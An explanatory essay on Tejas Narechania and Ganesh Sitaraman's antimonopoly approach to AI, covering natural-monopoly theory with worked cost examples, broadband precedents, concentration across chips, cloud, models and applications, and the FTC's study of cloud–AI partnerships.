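# Tejas Narechania on an Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence

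## Tejas Narechania and the American law of monopoly

Tejas N. Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, propose an antimonopoly approach to governing artificial intelligence. They argue that a few firms control much of the supply chain on which AI depends, and that governments should set rules for that market before the firms' power does lasting harm. They divide the supply chain, or AI stack, into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. For example, a person who typed a question into ChatGPT in 2023 was using an application that ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4, in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

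The argument developed over three texts. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania 2022) argued that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, meaning markets that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2023), a working paper of October 2023, widened the subject from applications to the whole AI stack. The *Yale Law & Policy Review* published a revised version under the same title the following year (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024). The revision is more careful. It drops a section on entry restrictions and licensing, adds one on the limits of open-source AI, and notes that antitrust enforcement should not be abandoned. The draft warned of "an AI oligopoly", while the published abstract warns of "an unregulated AI oligopoly". The added word matters because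 a lawyer who thinks a market naturally tends towards one or a few firms will object less to their number than to the absence of public rules over them.

### From broadband to AI

Narechania came to AI from telephone and internet law. He has a degree in electrical engineering and computer science and a law degree from Columbia, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tejas Narechania*. He clerked for Judge Diane Wood of the federal court of appeals for the Seventh Circuit in 2011–2012 and for Justice Stephen Breyer of the Supreme Court in 2015–2016. In 2012–2013 he was special counsel at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone, cable and broadcasting companies, and advised it on network neutrality, according to TalksOnLaw's *Professor Tejas Narechania*. Berkeley Law (2016) announced that he would join its faculty that July and become a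 faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, a post he still holds.

Network neutrality is the principle that a company carrying internet traffic into people's homes should not favour some of it over the rest. Tim Wu wrote one of the earliest proposals for such rules. In 2014 he and Narechania proposed that the Commission classify the delivery of websites' data to a carrier's subscribers as a telecommunications service, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's (2014) summary of their plan. The carrier would then owe websites the duties of a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on fair terms.

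Narechania's essay of the same year, *Network Nepotism and the Market for Content Delivery*, explained why a carrier might misuse its position. The carrier owns the "last mile", the line into the subscriber's home, and a website has no other route to that subscriber. The Commission had just proposed to let carriers sell priority on this line, and Comcast was entering content delivery, a competitive business in which firms such as Akamai keep copies of popular material on servers around the internet so that it arrives faster. Narechania worried that a carrier could now disadvantage an online shop's traffic just because the shop had hired a rival delivery company. That would make the rival's service less valuable and the carrier's own look better by comparison.

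Competition law had tended to discount this kind of worry. On the standard theory, a monopolist can already take its full profit in the market it controls and gains nothing by capturing a second one. Narechania replied that the theory has exceptions. For example, a carrier that cannot raise its broadband price, because regulators or the press would object, can recover the forgone profit in an adjacent market. He granted that a carrier with its own delivery service might also cut costs for websites. He had little direct evidence of harm in content delivery, because carriers had barely entered that market. His examples came from adjacent markets, such as a telephone company that had blocked internet calling and mobile carriers that had blocked Google's payment app in favour of their own. The later argument about AI applies the same reasoning to cloud providers and to owners of foundation models,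 which are large models, trained on broad data, that other firms can build applications on.

Narechania (2022), in *Convergence and a Case for Broadband Rate Regulation*, estimated that about 20 per cent of Americans have a monopoly broadband provider and found that they face substantially higher prices for comparatively worse service. Because the cost of laying a network varies a great deal with geography, he compared places a few minutes' drive apart, in some cases two ends of one road. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Discussing Broadband Rate Regulation with Professor Tejas Narechania* (2023) describes one result. An AT&T package cost $45 a month for the first year and $55 after that, whether or not AT&T had a competitor in the area. Customers got 50 megabits per second where it had one, but only about 15 on average where it didn't, well under the 25 that the Commission then required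 of broadband.

In the same interview he described a regulatory mistake that is closely relevant to AI. Federal cable law allowed price control only where a cable company lacked effective competition, and a rival television service from a telephone company counted as competition. When AT&T, a telephone company, launched a streaming service called DirecTV Now, the cable company Charter cited it in asking the Commission to lift price control, and the Commission agreed. But a household needs a fast internet connection to stream television, and in the places concerned Charter was in effect the only firm selling one. The new competition in television did not extend to the internet service it depended on. Narechania and Sitaraman draw the same distinction for AI, where companies announce new applications seemingly every day but a small oligopoly controls the underlying technologies.

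Narechania's remedy for broadband was to regulate prices only where a carrier had no competitor, and only until one appeared. One old objection to price control is that regulators usually know less about a company's costs than the company does, so he would have them copy prices from competitive towns instead of auditing the carrier's books. Another is that it deters investment. He answered that the rule would never apply to a firm that entered a competitive market, or that made a monopoly market competitive by entering it. It would apply only to a firm that set out to be the sole provider in an unserved area, and such firms already accept conditions on price and quality in return for federal subsidies.

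He found that monopolists under those conditions gave customers better value than unregulated monopolists did, but not as good as customers got from competition. The comparison is imperfect because the regulated carriers had also received public money, which may explain part of the difference. His benchmark is also hard to apply to AI. Broadband markets are local, so a regulator can compare one town with the next, but chips and large models sell nationally or worldwide, which leaves no neighboring market for comparison.

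By 2023 he had turned to cloud services. He and his Berkeley colleague Nick Merrill studied the content delivery networks he had written about in 2014, and in June 2023 they sent their findings to the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. Gonzalez (2024), in *New Member Spotlight*, reports that nearly all of the 10,000 most popular websites used such a network, and that three companies, Cloudflare, Fastly and Amazon, served 95.6 per cent of those that did. Narechania and Merrill accepted that this concentration may make the internet faster and more reliable, but warned that an attack on one large provider could cause widespread outages.

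### Antitrust and the law of regulated industries

American law has two main ways of dealing with private economic power, and both took shape in the late nineteenth century. One is antitrust law, which applies to nearly every business. It forbids certain conduct, such as conspiring with competitors or using unfair means to keep a monopoly, and it allows the authorities to challenge mergers. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or an injured company enforces it by suing a firm. A court then decides whether that firm broke the law, and any remedy binds only that firm. A company that won its monopoly by fair means may generally keep it and charge what it likes.

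The second answer is to regulate a whole industry, whether or not any company in it has misbehaved. Legislatures choose businesses that the rest of the economy cannot do without, such as railways, telephone companies and power grids, and require them all to serve every customer, charge reasonable rates and treat similar customers alike. A specialised commission usually applies the rules. Suppose a railway charges less to haul coal from its own mine than from a competitor's. Under antitrust law, the competitor must go to court and prove that the railway unlawfully used monopoly power. If the railway is subject to an equal-rates rule, it had to offer the competitor the same rate from the start, and the commission can order it to compensate the competitor regardless of its intent.

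Lawyers called this second body of law the law of common carriers, of public service corporations and of public utilities, and later "regulated industries", according to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*. It was once a central subject. Felix Frankfurter taught public utilities at Harvard for nineteen years before he joined the Supreme Court, according to Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, the textbook that gave the field its current name, NPU law. Narechania and Sitaraman's definition of antimonopoly tools includes both this tradition and antitrust, along with any other policy against the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopoly and oligopoly.

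NPU rules governed American transport, energy, communications and banking from the early twentieth century until roughly the 1970s. The LPE Project's *Ganesh Sitaraman* argues that these rules were designed to disperse economic activity, and that deregulation then concentrated it. The causes of the change were partly intellectual. In *Reviving the Law of Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, Ricks and Sitaraman (2022) blame a distrust of public administration that both political parties came to share, along with faith that markets would regulate themselves. Law schools adopted similar thinking, and Boyd, in *NPU and the Long Interregnum*, remembers the lesson that antitrust should concern itself only with consumer welfare. Natural monopoly became what McNish (2026) calls a unicorn, because theory could describe it but nobody expected to find one.

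The people who tell this story want to revive the field, but some old monopolies did give way to competition. Narechania says that internet calling brought plenty of competition to telephone service, so regulators had good reason to withdraw from it. A market that looks like a natural monopoly under one technology may stop being one under the next, which weakens the case for utility rules for a technology as unsettled as AI. McNish takes this point seriously and offers a five-part test, drawn partly from the experience of deregulation, for deciding which products the law should treat as natural monopolies.

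Sitaraman has done much to organise the revival. He directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university centre on political economy and regulation. He was also senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren and advised her presidential campaign, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Ganesh Sitaraman*. He wrote a textbook with Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, which Ricks and Sitaraman describe as the first entirely new one to integrate the field in 25 years. His centre now runs an annual conference and an online workshop for scholars of the subject, and it has commissioned a poll on AI. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Project on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* reports that the poll found Americans worry about concentrated power in the AI industry and support antimonopoly rules. The finding would carry more weight if the centre that commissioned the poll had no position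 on the issue.

Another idea that Narechania and Sitaraman later applied to AI came from *The Public Option* (2019), which Sitaraman wrote with Anne Alstott of Yale. The book argues for government services that anyone can afford and that exist alongside private ones. Vanderbilt Law School's *Public options can strengthen society* gives public schools and public swimming pools as everyday examples. Such a service gives a private firm's customers an alternative without controlling what the firm may charge.

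Narechania and Sitaraman differ somewhat on regulation. In his broadband work, Narechania treats public control of prices as a temporary measure that ends when a competitor enters the market. Sitaraman has written a book on the failings of deregulated air travel, and in Vanderbilt University's *The Price of Deregulation* (2025) he argues more broadly that providers of essential services, such as energy, transport and banking, need different rules from small businesses. Their joint article accommodates both views by recommending some rules to create competition and others to govern firms that face little of it.

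### The limits of the claim

Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 article is about market concentration in AI and the harm that follows from it. They disclaim any attempt to address every problem with AI or to offer a comprehensive scheme for governing it, so the article is narrower than its title may suggest. They think market concentration is neglected, but they do not rank it above misinformation, lost jobs or biased software, and their argument does not require them to. They see rules on market structure as a complement to rules on what AI applications may do. Competition might reward a less biased product, for instance, but they write that neither competition nor regulation is sure to cure algorithmic bias.

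They also mention three ways their tools could become law without choosing one. Courts might extend old common-law duties to new firms, agencies might write rules under existing statutes, or Congress might pass new statutes. This is a considerable gap for a reader who wants to know whether the tools could be adopted, because the routes differ in who decides, how long the decision takes and how easily a later government can reverse it.

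## 2022: the argument that machine learning is a natural monopoly

Narechania published *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* in the Iowa Law Review in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper is about applications that companies build with machine learning, in which a computer works out its own rules from examples. A program that recommends songs is one such application. Narechania objected that many of these applications gather vast amounts of personal information and that many produce systematically biased results. He thought policymakers had offered only partial remedies because they had overlooked the possibility, already suggested intuitively by scholars in several disciplines, that some of these systems are natural monopolies. If they are, policymakers can draw on more than a century of legal experience with such businesses.

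Narechania claimed only that "some" machine learning applications "may be" natural monopolies, particularly where they are costly to develop, the computing needed to optimise them is expensive, and network effects are strong. Two years later, Narechania and Sitaraman described the 2022 article as having shown that machine learning has natural monopoly characteristics "even under narrow economic definitions". That wording drops the restriction to some applications, so readers of only the later article may think he had made a broader claim.

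### What makes a monopoly natural

Whether a monopoly is natural depends on costs, and the number of firms in the market today does not settle it. Economists call the condition subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then costs are subadditive when

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing the total between two firms. In words, one firm is cheaper than two. A market with five competitors can meet this condition, and a company that bought up all its rivals may fail it.

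Under an older test, an industry was a natural monopoly if a firm's average cost kept falling as it produced more. *Economic Foundations*, an essay on the website Knowledge Problem, credits the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig with changing the definition in work that began in the late 1970s. For a single product, an average cost that always falls guarantees subadditivity, but the reverse isn't true. A firm's average cost may start to rise, for instance because it is running out of capacity, while expanding that firm still costs less than setting up a second one.

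To see how the condition applies to machine learning, consider an example with invented figures. Training an application costs $100 million, answering each query costs 1 cent, and the public makes 10 billion queries. A single firm spends $100 million on training and $100 million on answers, for a total of $200 million, or 2 cents a query. If two firms split the demand equally, each spends $100 million on training and $50 million on answers. Together they spend $300 million, or 3 cents a query. The extra $100 million pays for a second round of training, which gives the public nothing new if the two products are identical.

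With costs of this shape, the extra expense always equals one round of training, however the two firms divide the queries. What changes is its size relative to the market:

| Queries | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $110 million (11 cents each) | $210 million (21 cents each) | 91% |
| 10 billion | $200 million (2 cents each) | $300 million (3 cents each) | 50% |
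| 1 trillion | $10.1 billion (1.01 cents each) | $10.2 billion (1.02 cents each) | 1% |

All three rows meet the formal definition. But a government would have little reason to worry about 1 per cent waste, and customers might gladly pay it to have a choice of supplier. Anyone who argues for regulation on the grounds of natural monopoly therefore has to show that the fixed cost is large compared with demand, which is harder than showing that there is one.

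Duplicated spending also makes competition unstable. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second factory, each owner can win customers by undercutting the other, until the price falls to the cost of making one more ball and neither recovers the cost of building. In the machine-learning example, the price would fall towards 1 cent and each firm would lose the $100 million it spent on training. Eventually one would leave the market or the two would merge. The survivor could then charge, say, 5 cents. If demand stayed the same, it would take in $500 million, $300 million of it profit.

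Such a profit ought to attract a challenger, but that depends partly on whether the challenger could get its money back if the venture failed. Baumol, Panzar and Willig stressed this point, according to *Economic Foundations*. An airline that abandons a route can fly the same aircraft somewhere else, so it risks little by trying. A company that abandons a machine-learning application can sell its chips or use them for another project, but it cannot recover what it spent on computing time. If it rented the computers, as many developers do, it has no chips to sell either.

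### The argument from computing costs

His first reason for thinking that machine learning fits this pattern is the cost of computing. All software is expensive to write, because it takes skilled programmers and computing power, but the company can then send out copies over the internet for almost nothing. Machine learning adds the cost of training, in which a computer works through a large set of examples many times and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions are good enough. Answering a query only requires running the finished model.

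Goldstein and Salib quote the central passage of Narechania's argument, though they reject his conclusion because rivals can now match a leading model within months at much lower cost. In it, he describes the fixed computing costs of training as "comparatively high" and the cost of answering queries afterwards as "comparatively low", and infers that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive". He also writes that the "average marginal" computing cost of each query is likely to keep falling, which uses the terms loosely. In the illustration above, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more query, stays at 1 cent, while the average cost falls from 11 cents at a billion queries to 2 cents at 10 billion because more customers share the cost of training.

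The distinction matters because only a cost that a second firm would have to pay again in full counts as evidence of a natural monopoly. The two kinds of cost are easy to confuse in some figures that Narechania and Sitaraman later gave for large language models. Meta used $25 million worth of Nvidia chips and $100,000 of power to train LLaMA-65B. Another estimate they cite is that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers to offer ChatGPT to every user of its search engine, Bing. At their price of $200,000 for a server's eight chips, the chips would cost at least $4 billion.

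The second sum is far larger, but it is weaker evidence of natural monopoly. The number of servers a company needs grows with its number of users, so two companies with half the users each would need roughly half the servers each. A bill of $4 billion makes it hard for a small company to serve everyone, but it does not show that one company could do so more cheaply than two. The comparison is rough, because the figures concern different systems and Meta can keep using its chips after training ends. Still, it suggests that the argument from computing is strongest for applications that are costly to train and very cheap to run, and that large language models may not be the best example.

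### The argument from data

His second ground is the data-network effect. A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. People who use a song recommender don't generally talk to each other through it, but their data can improve it for everyone. The company records which songs its listeners finish and which they skip, and retrains the recommender on those records. Better suggestions attract more listeners, who leave more records.

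Being first matters because some data do not exist until the product is in use. Before anyone launches a recommender, every company must train on whatever data it can find, such as old sales figures or published playlists. The first company to launch can then see how customers respond to its recommendations. In a sentence that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania says that this company "gains access to more recent and more relevant training data" before any competitor. A latecomer with $100 million can buy as much training as the leader did, but not the leader's record of its own customers unless the leader agrees to sell it. With a worse product, the latecomer will also attract fewer customers of its own to learn from.

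Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, argue that when data lose relevance over time, a company may do better to collect a limited amount of recent data than to keep an endless supply of older data. This weakens the claim that a leading company is safe because it has ten years of accumulated data, since much of that data may be worthless. But it fits the argument in Narechania's 2022 article, which refers to recent data. If only fresh data are useful, the company with the most customers now has the advantage. Its lead is also easier to lose, because if its customers leave, it will soon have no useful data to learn from.

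The strength of the effect also depends on when more data stops improving the product. Suppose a recommender improves quickly over its first million listeners and hardly at all after that. A market of 50 million listeners then has room for many companies with equally good products. If the recommender keeps improving all the way to 50 million, only one company can have the best one. The point at which improvement levels off probably varies a good deal between applications. A program that detects a rare disease may need records from a whole country to include enough cases, while a music recommender can collect plenty of data on popular songs in a week. This variation is a reason to take seriously the condition that network effects be especially strong.

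The argument from data is about quality, but the formula for subadditivity compares costs. The difference in quality can be expressed as the amount a firm with fewer users would have to spend to eliminate it. If each of the two firms in the earlier illustration had to spend $20 million on outside data to match what a single firm would have learned from its customers for free, their combined cost would rise from $300 million to $340 million, while the single firm's cost would stay at $200 million.

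### Where the argument weakens

Narechania conceded that high fixed costs and low marginal costs prove little by themselves. Ordinary software has both, yet governments do not regulate word processors as utilities. In another passage that Goldstein and Salib reproduce, he explains that the fixed costs of software are "in absolute terms, not all that high". Writing a program may seem trivial compared with building a power plant and an electric grid. Competition in software therefore wastes less than competition in traditionally regulated industries, even where a software market technically meets the definition of a natural monopoly.

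This concession explains why training costs matter so much to the rest of the article. They might make a machine-learning application less like ordinary software and more like a power grid. The condition in the article's abstract is that these costs be "especially high", which leaves a regulator to decide what level qualifies. The table above suggests that no dollar figure could settle this, because the same training bill could be ruinous in a small market and minor in a large one.

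Differences between products also complicate the case for a single firm. Narechania accepted that a song recommender based on genre and another based on lyrics could both survive in one market. The formula assumes that the two firms make the same product, so the second firm's spending on training is wasted. If some listeners prefer recommendations based on lyrics, that spending benefits them. One company could offer both recommenders, and might do so more cheaply if they shared some of their training. Whether variety defeats the case for a single firm therefore depends on how much the different versions have in common.

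The article gives other examples of technology ending a natural monopoly. Railways came to face competition from long-haul trucks, and mobile telephones became an adequate substitute for wired ones. A textbook on regulation by Viscusi and colleagues, which Goldstein and Salib quote on the same history, concludes that a permanent natural monopoly is probably rare, and adds that regulation often outlasts the monopoly. Narechania's broadband proposal guarded against this by ending price control once a competitor arrived. A similar provision would be more urgent for machine learning, because nobody can count on the cost of training a model staying stable for decades. Railways, by contrast, kept their cost advantage from the late nineteenth century until trucks arrived in the 1920s, so legislators' assumptions about costs stayed roughly right throughout that period.

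### From natural monopoly to rate and service rules

Narechania argues that where a natural monopoly exists, public oversight typically disciplines the firm better than competition does. In the invented example, keeping two firms means spending $300 million on a service that one could provide for $200 million, but the public may pay $500 million if a single firm is left unregulated. Rate regulation accepts a single firm but holds its price near 2 cents a query, so that customers benefit from the lower cost. Service regulation sets out what the firm must provide, to whom and on what terms. The two usually go together, since a firm that may not raise its price can often make the same money by letting the service get worse.

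Narechania describes the older rules for utilities as protection against "extractive, anticompetitive, and undemocratic behaviors". He proposes that similar regulation of machine-learning applications could limit intrusive data collection and protect people against algorithmic redlining. The term "redlining" comes from maps on which American officials and lenders once marked certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, in red as bad places to lend. Algorithmic redlining occurs when software gives people worse terms or service for similar reasons, even if nobody has told it to consider race, because using a postcode can have the same effect.

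The reasoning behind regulating railway rates extends more easily to privacy if personal data count as part of the price. Many applications charge no money, so a monopolist that wants more from its users can ask for their location, contacts or listening history instead of raising a fee, and users with no alternative will probably agree. A commission that can forbid an excessive charge could, by the same logic, forbid excessive data collection. The older duty to serve everyone could apply to redlining. A telephone monopoly could not refuse to connect a poor district, and a commission might similarly require a lending application to be about as accurate for applicants from one neighbourhood as for those from another.

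One objection is that privacy and bias rules don't depend on the natural-monopoly argument. A legislature could forbid intrusive data collection by every company, however many competitors it had. The argument does explain why customers can't solve the problem by leaving, and it points to a specialised commission, which can revise its rules as the facts change. But it applies only where the cost conditions for a natural monopoly hold. It doesn't cover a biased hiring program in a crowded market, even though the presence of similar programs from other companies doesn't help the applicant it rejects.

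The two goals can also conflict. If a program makes more mistakes about some group because it was trained on too few examples of them, one remedy is to collect more data about that group, which a privacy rule would restrict. Someone would have to decide how much privacy to give up for more accuracy. Utility commissions are used to similar trade-offs, such as between the price and reliability of electricity, but they have much less experience with this one.

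In 2022 Narechania's main remedy for a natural monopoly was to accept the single firm and supervise it. His 2024 article with Sitaraman also recommends rules to create competition. A regulator would protect customers from the monopoly under the first remedy and try to end it under the second, but the two are compatible if some parts of the AI stack are natural monopolies and others aren't. McNish applies an updated version of the theory to antitrust, vertical separation, nondiscrimination rules, interoperability and shared governance. Under that approach, a finding of natural monopoly could lead to several remedies besides price controls.

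### The 2025 interview

Narechania returned to the subject in an hour-long TalksOnLaw interview, *AI Market Domination and the Natural Monopoly Problem*, released on 10 January 2025. The site's written introduction, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, describes market forces that may drive AI towards "natural monopoly or natural oligopoly". That phrase comes from the host's summary of the conversation, not Narechania's own words, so it is weak evidence of how he would now put the claim.

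Adding oligopoly would still make sense, because by 2025 several companies were selling advanced models, which would have been hard to square with a theory that predicted only one. A handout for lawyers that accompanies the interview, also called *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, defines a natural oligopoly as a similar structure with a few dominant firms. The definition leaves unclear whether a few firms are the cheapest arrangement or merely the most that the market can support, and the two numbers may differ. In the illustration above, one firm is always cheapest. But if the price somehow stayed at 5 cents, the market's $500 million of revenue would cover the costs of four firms, which would spend $400 million on training and $100 million on answers. A fifth firm would leave them all making a loss. The four could survive as long as they avoided a price war, but together they would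 spend more than twice as much as a single firm serving the whole market.

Both summaries are mainly about the rising cost of large models, whereas the 2022 article was about applications. The handout also describes network effects more broadly than Narechania had, saying that AI systems tend to improve as they gather more data. It leaves out his point about who gets customers' data first. The legal responses listed in the two documents include stronger antitrust enforcement, interoperability and publicly funded infrastructure. Neither mentions control of prices, which was half of the remedy in 2022, but the host may have left it out when summarizing.

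The introduction raises one remedy that directly addresses the argument from data: requiring dominant firms to share the data they have collected. A latecomer could then learn from the leader's customers without having to win them first. But sharing would give those customers' records to more companies, and the 2022 article had invoked natural monopoly partly to keep personal data out of companies' hands.

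## The harms Narechania and Sitaraman expect from concentration

Narechania and Sitaraman expect an unregulated AI oligopoly to do economic harm, weaken national security, widen inequality and damage democracy. When they wrote, companies had only recently begun to use AI widely, so there were few abuses to cite. Much of their evidence is therefore analogy or prediction, and only a few of their examples involve AI itself. They reasoned that AI companies would probably behave as the owners of operating systems, search engines and online marketplaces had.

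### Prices and quality

A company without competitors can raise its prices, charge some customers more than others, or refuse to sell to some of them. In chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest circuits, and TSMC is by far the largest manufacturer. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that ASML has not obviously done any of these things. But during a shortage, TSMC put Apple ahead of companies that needed networking and PC chips, and Apple reportedly reserved all of TSMC's capacity for the most advanced chips TSMC then made. These events date from 2020 and 2021 and did not involve AI developers. They may not have been abuses, since a manufacturer short of capacity has to put someone first.

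Their evidence on cloud prices comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm. It estimated in 2021 that Amazon's cloud business earned margins of about 30 per cent, and that the top fifty public software companies could recover about $100 billion in market value by running their own computers. The $100 billion is how much their share value would rise if investors expected the savings to last, not the amount the companies overpay each year. If investors valued a company at 20 times its annual profit, for example, the $100 billion would correspond to savings of $5 billion a year.

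These companies started in the cloud because a start-up can't afford a data centre. Once they are large, owning computers would be cheaper, but they stay because their software and staff are adapted to the cloud and moving is expensive. The estimate covers ordinary software companies before ChatGPT and comes from a technology investor that would benefit from lower cloud bills. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that computing has become cheaper. A 30 per cent margin is consistent with weak competition but doesn't prove it.

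Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the owner of a leading model could raise the price of using it. Many developers cannot download such a model and can reach it only through its API, the interface that carries their requests to it. So far, the price of using models has fallen. Concentration could also harm quality, even if models were free. If the only one or two models available for some purpose have a flaw, every application built on them will have it too.

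### Favouring one's own products

Self-preferencing occurs when the owner of a platform favours its own products over those of competitors that depend on it. OpenAI, for instance, sells API access to developers whose applications may compete with its own. It could charge them more than it charges its own teams, give its teams new versions early, or shut a competitor out. Narechania and Sitaraman also borrow a hypothetical example from Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, in which someone asks Microsoft's Bing what to do at the weekend and it suggests playing Call of Duty, a video game that Microsoft owns. Narechania had worried about self-preferencing by broadband carriers in 2014.

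Narechania and Sitaraman do have one case from AI, which Bloomberg and Reuters reported in March 2023. Microsoft licenses its search data to some smaller search engines, and it threatened to cut them off for breaking its terms of service when they tried to train their own AI models on the data. Microsoft was using its control of something its competitors needed to restrict them in a new market, though a company may have ordinary reasons to limit what licensees do with its data. The article also cites a report that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many chips to companies trying to compete with it. That would be a clear case of discrimination in AI, but the source is a specialist website, not a court record or an official inquiry.

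Narechania and Sitaraman accept that vertical integration, where one company operates in several layers of the stack, can also bring benefits. Their main example is chips. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft depend on Nvidia's chips but are designing their own, while Nvidia has begun to offer cloud computing. The large technology companies may still need Nvidia to train models. But answering queries takes less computing power and is often repetitive, so a company can design a cheaper chip for it, tailored to its own models. Nvidia also benefits from running supercomputers, partly because talented engineers want to work on them.

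Narechania and Sitaraman think competition would be strongest if several companies made these chips and none of them had a stake in cloud services. But the industry seems to be moving from Nvidia's dominance towards a few companies that both make chips and run cloud services. Each could favour its own products, and a newcomer might have to enter both businesses at once. These companies are also Nvidia's most serious challengers, so a rule that kept them out of chipmaking to weaken Nvidia's monopoly could instead protect it.

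American regulators faced a similar question when cable companies began to sell internet access. Some people wanted the companies to let competing providers, such as America Online, offer service over the same wires. Others replied that a provider had to control the wires to make the service work well. Narechania and Sitaraman think the answer for AI is uncertain, and warn that companies can use technical arguments to defend a commercial interest. For now, they would not require separate ownership of chips and cloud computing.

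### Copying, acquisitions and lock-in

A cloud provider can see which of its customers' products are succeeding and build its own versions. Narechania and Sitaraman predict that owners of foundation models could do the same to applications built on them. Several software companies have accused Amazon of copying their products in this way, which critics call "strip mining". The shares of one of them, Elastic, fell in 2019 after Amazon released competing software. These cases are an imperfect analogy, because some of the complaints came from developers of open-source software, which others are generally free to reuse. Economists have also modelled a "kill zone" around dominant platforms, in which investors refuse to fund a start-up because they expect the platform to crush it. Their paper shows how investors might come to hold back, but does not measure how many AI start-ups went without money.

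A dominant company can also buy a start-up before it becomes a threat. The public then loses a future competitor, and the start-up's investors may earn less than if it had grown independently. The article supports this point with scholarship on earlier technology companies and does not name any AI acquisition.

Lock-in makes it costly for customers to leave a cloud provider. Cloud services often do not work together, each needs its own expertise, contracts run for several years, and providers charge egress fees for moving data out. Suppose a company stores its records with one provider and finds a cheaper one. It must pay to move the records, rewrite software that relied on the old provider's tools, retrain its engineers, and perhaps keep paying until the old contract ends. Switching saves money only if the new provider's lower prices outweigh these costs. Narechania and Sitaraman draw on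 a 2020 congressional investigation of digital markets and a later federal inquiry into cloud computing. Customers do face these costs, but neither inquiry was about AI in particular.

Narechania and Sitaraman expect the harms to reinforce one another. If people come to expect an AI assistant in their word processor, a company that wants to compete with Microsoft Office will need access to a good model. If it can't trust another company to supply one, it must build its own, which makes entering the word processor market far more expensive.

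### Security, inequality and democracy

The security argument begins with the single points of failure that concentration creates. A war, pandemic or storm that closed TSMC's factories would leave few other sources of advanced chips. American officials worry most about a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Although such a disaster is hypothetical, the dependence on TSMC already exists. Competition alone wouldn't remove the risk, because the same war could close two competing manufacturers if both were in Taiwan.

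A large cloud provider is another such point, like the content delivery networks that Narechania and Merrill had warned about. If a cloud provider failed, even through an employee's mistake, dozens of AI applications could stop for hours or days, and their owners could not easily restart them elsewhere. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2023 US Treasury report in which many financial institutions feared that a failure at one cloud provider would spread through their sector. They also give hypothetical examples of failures in models. If only one company could supply a diagnostic model, and that model was trained on faulty data, it might mislead doctors everywhere during a pandemic. An army that used one model for many purposes could suffer deadly errors. They add that an oligopoly would charge the military high prices and put profitable work ahead of national security needs.

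Their argument about inequality is mostly prediction. They expect a few companies to capture most of the returns from AI and pass them to shareholders, executives and some engineers. They cite Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of technology companies, who observed that General Motors employed more people in the depths of the Great Depression than Google or Facebook did at their peak market value. They also expect companies in rich countries to profit from data gathered in poorer ones, and systems built mainly on English to put more pressure on endangered languages. More competition might lower the companies' profits, but it would do little for the countries that supplied the data if the competitors were all American.

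Narechania and Sitaraman expect concentration to harm democracy in two ways. First, if most people get information through a few models, the owners of those models gain influence over what people read and discuss, which they might use to make money or promote personal beliefs. Second, large companies turn wealth into political power by lobbying, including on taxes and labour law. For this second argument, Narechania and Sitaraman rely on political scientists who found that when wealthy Americans disagree with the majority, the majority's views have almost no effect on policy. That research is about American politics in general, so applying it to AI is their own inference. Splitting up an oligopoly might not reduce lobbying much, because companies that compete for customers can still lobby together through a trade association.

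### The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships

A few months after the article appeared, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published evidence that its authors had lacked. The staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, another AI developer. The FTC can demand documents for a general study without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand over their contracts, their analyses of competition and evidence of how much influence the partners had over each other. The companies supplied material until September.

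Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, according to public reports, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The cloud companies gained significant equity and certain rights to revenue, and much of the money was to return to them as payment for computing. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend at least $4 billion over five years with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it for its own work.

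Some terms gave the partners better treatment than other customers received. Some of their computing discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, although staff could not compare them with discounts that other customers had negotiated privately. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one contract, the cloud company also negotiated protection against self-preferencing by the AI developer. The contract effectively prevented the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available in its partner's cloud, or from keeping substantially better models for itself. A small application developer would have little hope of getting such protection.

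The FTC also found opportunities for copying. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and one of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. The FTC noted when it released the report that all three cloud companies also develop AI models, so they were learning from companies they competed with. This differs from the complaints against Amazon, because OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share and received money and computing in return. But they may have had little choice, since few other companies could supply that much money or computing.

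The cloud companies learn about other developers too. Each runs a service that gives customers access to models from many companies, and at least one used its sales figures for those models when making business decisions. The staff did not establish whether any of the three had used such figures to imitate a successful model.

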